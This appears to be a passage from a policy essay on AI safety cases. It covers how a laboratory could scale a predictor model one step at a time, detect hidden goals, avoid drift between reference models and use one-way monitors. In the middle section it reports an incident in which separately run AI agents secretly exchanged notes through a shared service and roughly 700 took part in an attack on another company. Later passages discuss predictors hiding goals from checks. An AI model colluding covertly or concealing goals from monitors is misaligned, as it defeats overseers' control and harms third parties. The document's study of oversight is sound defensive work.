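| Conditions that void the claim | Any warning sign; a new architecture or training stage; memory shared between questions; a retrained Explainer; a larger reasoning budget; published evidence that the check can fail within the range |

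The property adapts the test with the reservoir manager. It is much narrower than "the predictor has no goals", but a tester can measure it. The warning signs are included because a mechanism inside a network sometimes forms before the behaviour it supports.

The permitted step lets the laboratory train a larger predictor, but not rely on it. Extending the claim to deployment at four times the computation would require assuming that nothing important appears within that step. Gemma's use of a stored rhyme appeared between 12 and 27 billion parameters, only a 2.25-fold increase. Testing the larger predictor before anyone uses it requires the weaker assumption that the check still works one step up in scale.

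The row on hypothesis space covers very few of the questions customers would want to ask. The laboratory would have to restrict the predictor to problems it can express in small worlds, or admit that its case for other questions rests on the argument from training. The second is more likely, and an honest safety case would make that reliance obvious.

Conditions that void a safety argument work only if somebody acts on them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case from that year in which OpenAI ran many copies of an AI agent in separate test sessions. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they found they could leave one another notes in a shared software service. An OpenAI team saw some of this unauthorised communication in late May but didn't understand its significance. The tests continued until security monitoring set off a wider investigation on 19 July. By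 then, roughly 700 agents had taken part in an attack on another company.

A predictor could stop being stateless for a similarly mundane reason, such as an engineer adding a shared cache to save money. The claim should therefore name who can suspend the predictor and require that person to do so as soon as a condition is met, without waiting to find out what it means. In the meantime, the laboratory could go back to the last predictor that passed.

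Lu and Bengio add that the boundary of the system under assurance is relative, so a claim about the predictor alone does not cover the predictor combined with an agent that uses its forecasts. That combination needs its own safety case. They also recommend monitors that receive copies of a system's actions through a one-way channel, so the system can't detect or influence the monitors.

The EU's code already requires something like the last row. Developers who sign it must report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. The code lists an increase in computation at the time of use as one example of a reason to update. Developers must also send an update at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

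Outsiders may still be unable to verify the claim. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about the speed of research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, welcomes the company's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A laboratory that wants to keep its training computation secret could give the exact figures to an auditor and publish only whether the predictor is inside the range, though the public would have to trust the auditor.

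### Checking each size before the next

A laboratory could extend the claim one doubling at a time until it covered predictors as large as the leading models. Going from 8 billion parameters to about a trillion takes seven doublings. If the training data also double at each step, each predictor takes four times as much computation to train as the one before.

The extra training is affordable. Each predictor costs a quarter as much as the next, so all the earlier ones together add less than a third to the cost of the last. Time is a bigger problem. If each step takes three months to train and test, seven steps take 21 months, in which METR's time horizons would grow about 57-fold at the current rate. A laboratory that followed this plan could fall far behind its competitors.

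Comparing each predictor only with the previous one is a serious problem, because many small steps can cross a threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose the predictor's lean towards some outcome grows from zero by 0.2 percentage points per step, and the tests can detect only differences of at least 0.5 points. These comparisons would never reveal the change, even though the lean would reach 1.4 points after seven steps. Comparing each predictor with the correct answers in artificial worlds would reveal it at the third step, when the lean reaches 0.6 points.

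Existing rules differ in how well they prevent such drift. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. If each new model had been three times ahead of the one before, the second would have been nine times ahead of the last one assessed and would have required a new assessment. A rule that compared each model only with its predecessor would have allowed 2,187-fold growth over seven models without a new assessment.

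Drift could occur under the EU's code because developers may disregard minor increases. The code limits this by requiring a reference model to have completed the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code appeared. It describes the steps that similar models may skip as exempted parts of that assessment, which suggests that a model that skipped them hasn't completed it and can't become the next reference model. This isn't explicit in the code, and a developer might read it differently.

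A fixed point of comparison does not help if the check gets worse as predictors grow. Suppose the check catches 95% of goal-directed predictors at 8 billion parameters and loses a tenth of its catch rate at each step up in size. After seven steps it catches only 45%. If the false alarm rate stays at 5%, a clean result starts out 19 times as likely for a predictor without goals as for one with them, but ends up only 1.7 times as likely. The laboratory can guard against this by planting new goals at every size and measuring the catch rate again. But these measurements would not show whether goals that arise on their own become harder to find, because planted goals may stay easy to find even then.

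The objection has most force when a goal appears suddenly. Smaller steps don't make it less likely that the laboratory will cross such a threshold on the way to a trillion parameters. They do reduce how far past it the laboratory gets before it tests again. This matters if a new goal is detectable at first, while the predictor is still too weak to hide it. Suppose this stage lasts for a certain range of training computation and is equally likely to begin at any point between two tested predictors, measured on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the laboratory tests a predictor during this stage is then:

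| The goal stays detectable while computation grows | Steps of 4 times | Steps of 10 times | Steps of 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 10 times | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 100 times | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If there is a wide range of scale over which a predictor has a goal but can't yet hide it, increasing scale by 4 times at each step gives the laboratory several chances to find the goal, which is useful because no check catches everything. If a predictor can hide its goal as soon as it has one, no step size helps, and the laboratory has to rely on the argument from training.

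Forecasts could give some extra warning. Before each step, the laboratory could write down what it expects the next predictor to score on every warning sign, much as Guide Labs predicted the interpretability of its 8-billion-parameter model from smaller ones. A score far from the forecast would be a reason to stop and take smaller steps, even if it was within the limits.

Nobody appears to have measured the range of scale over which a predictor's goal stays detectable, so a laboratory would now have to guess how much to scale up between tests. It could get a rough estimate by planting the same goal in predictors of several sizes and rewarding each one for hiding it from the check. If hiding first worked at 64 times the computation at which the goal first affected answers, testing at every fourfold increase would allow about three tests in between. Because these predictors would have been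 trained to hide the goal, one that arose without that training would probably stay detectable over a wider range.
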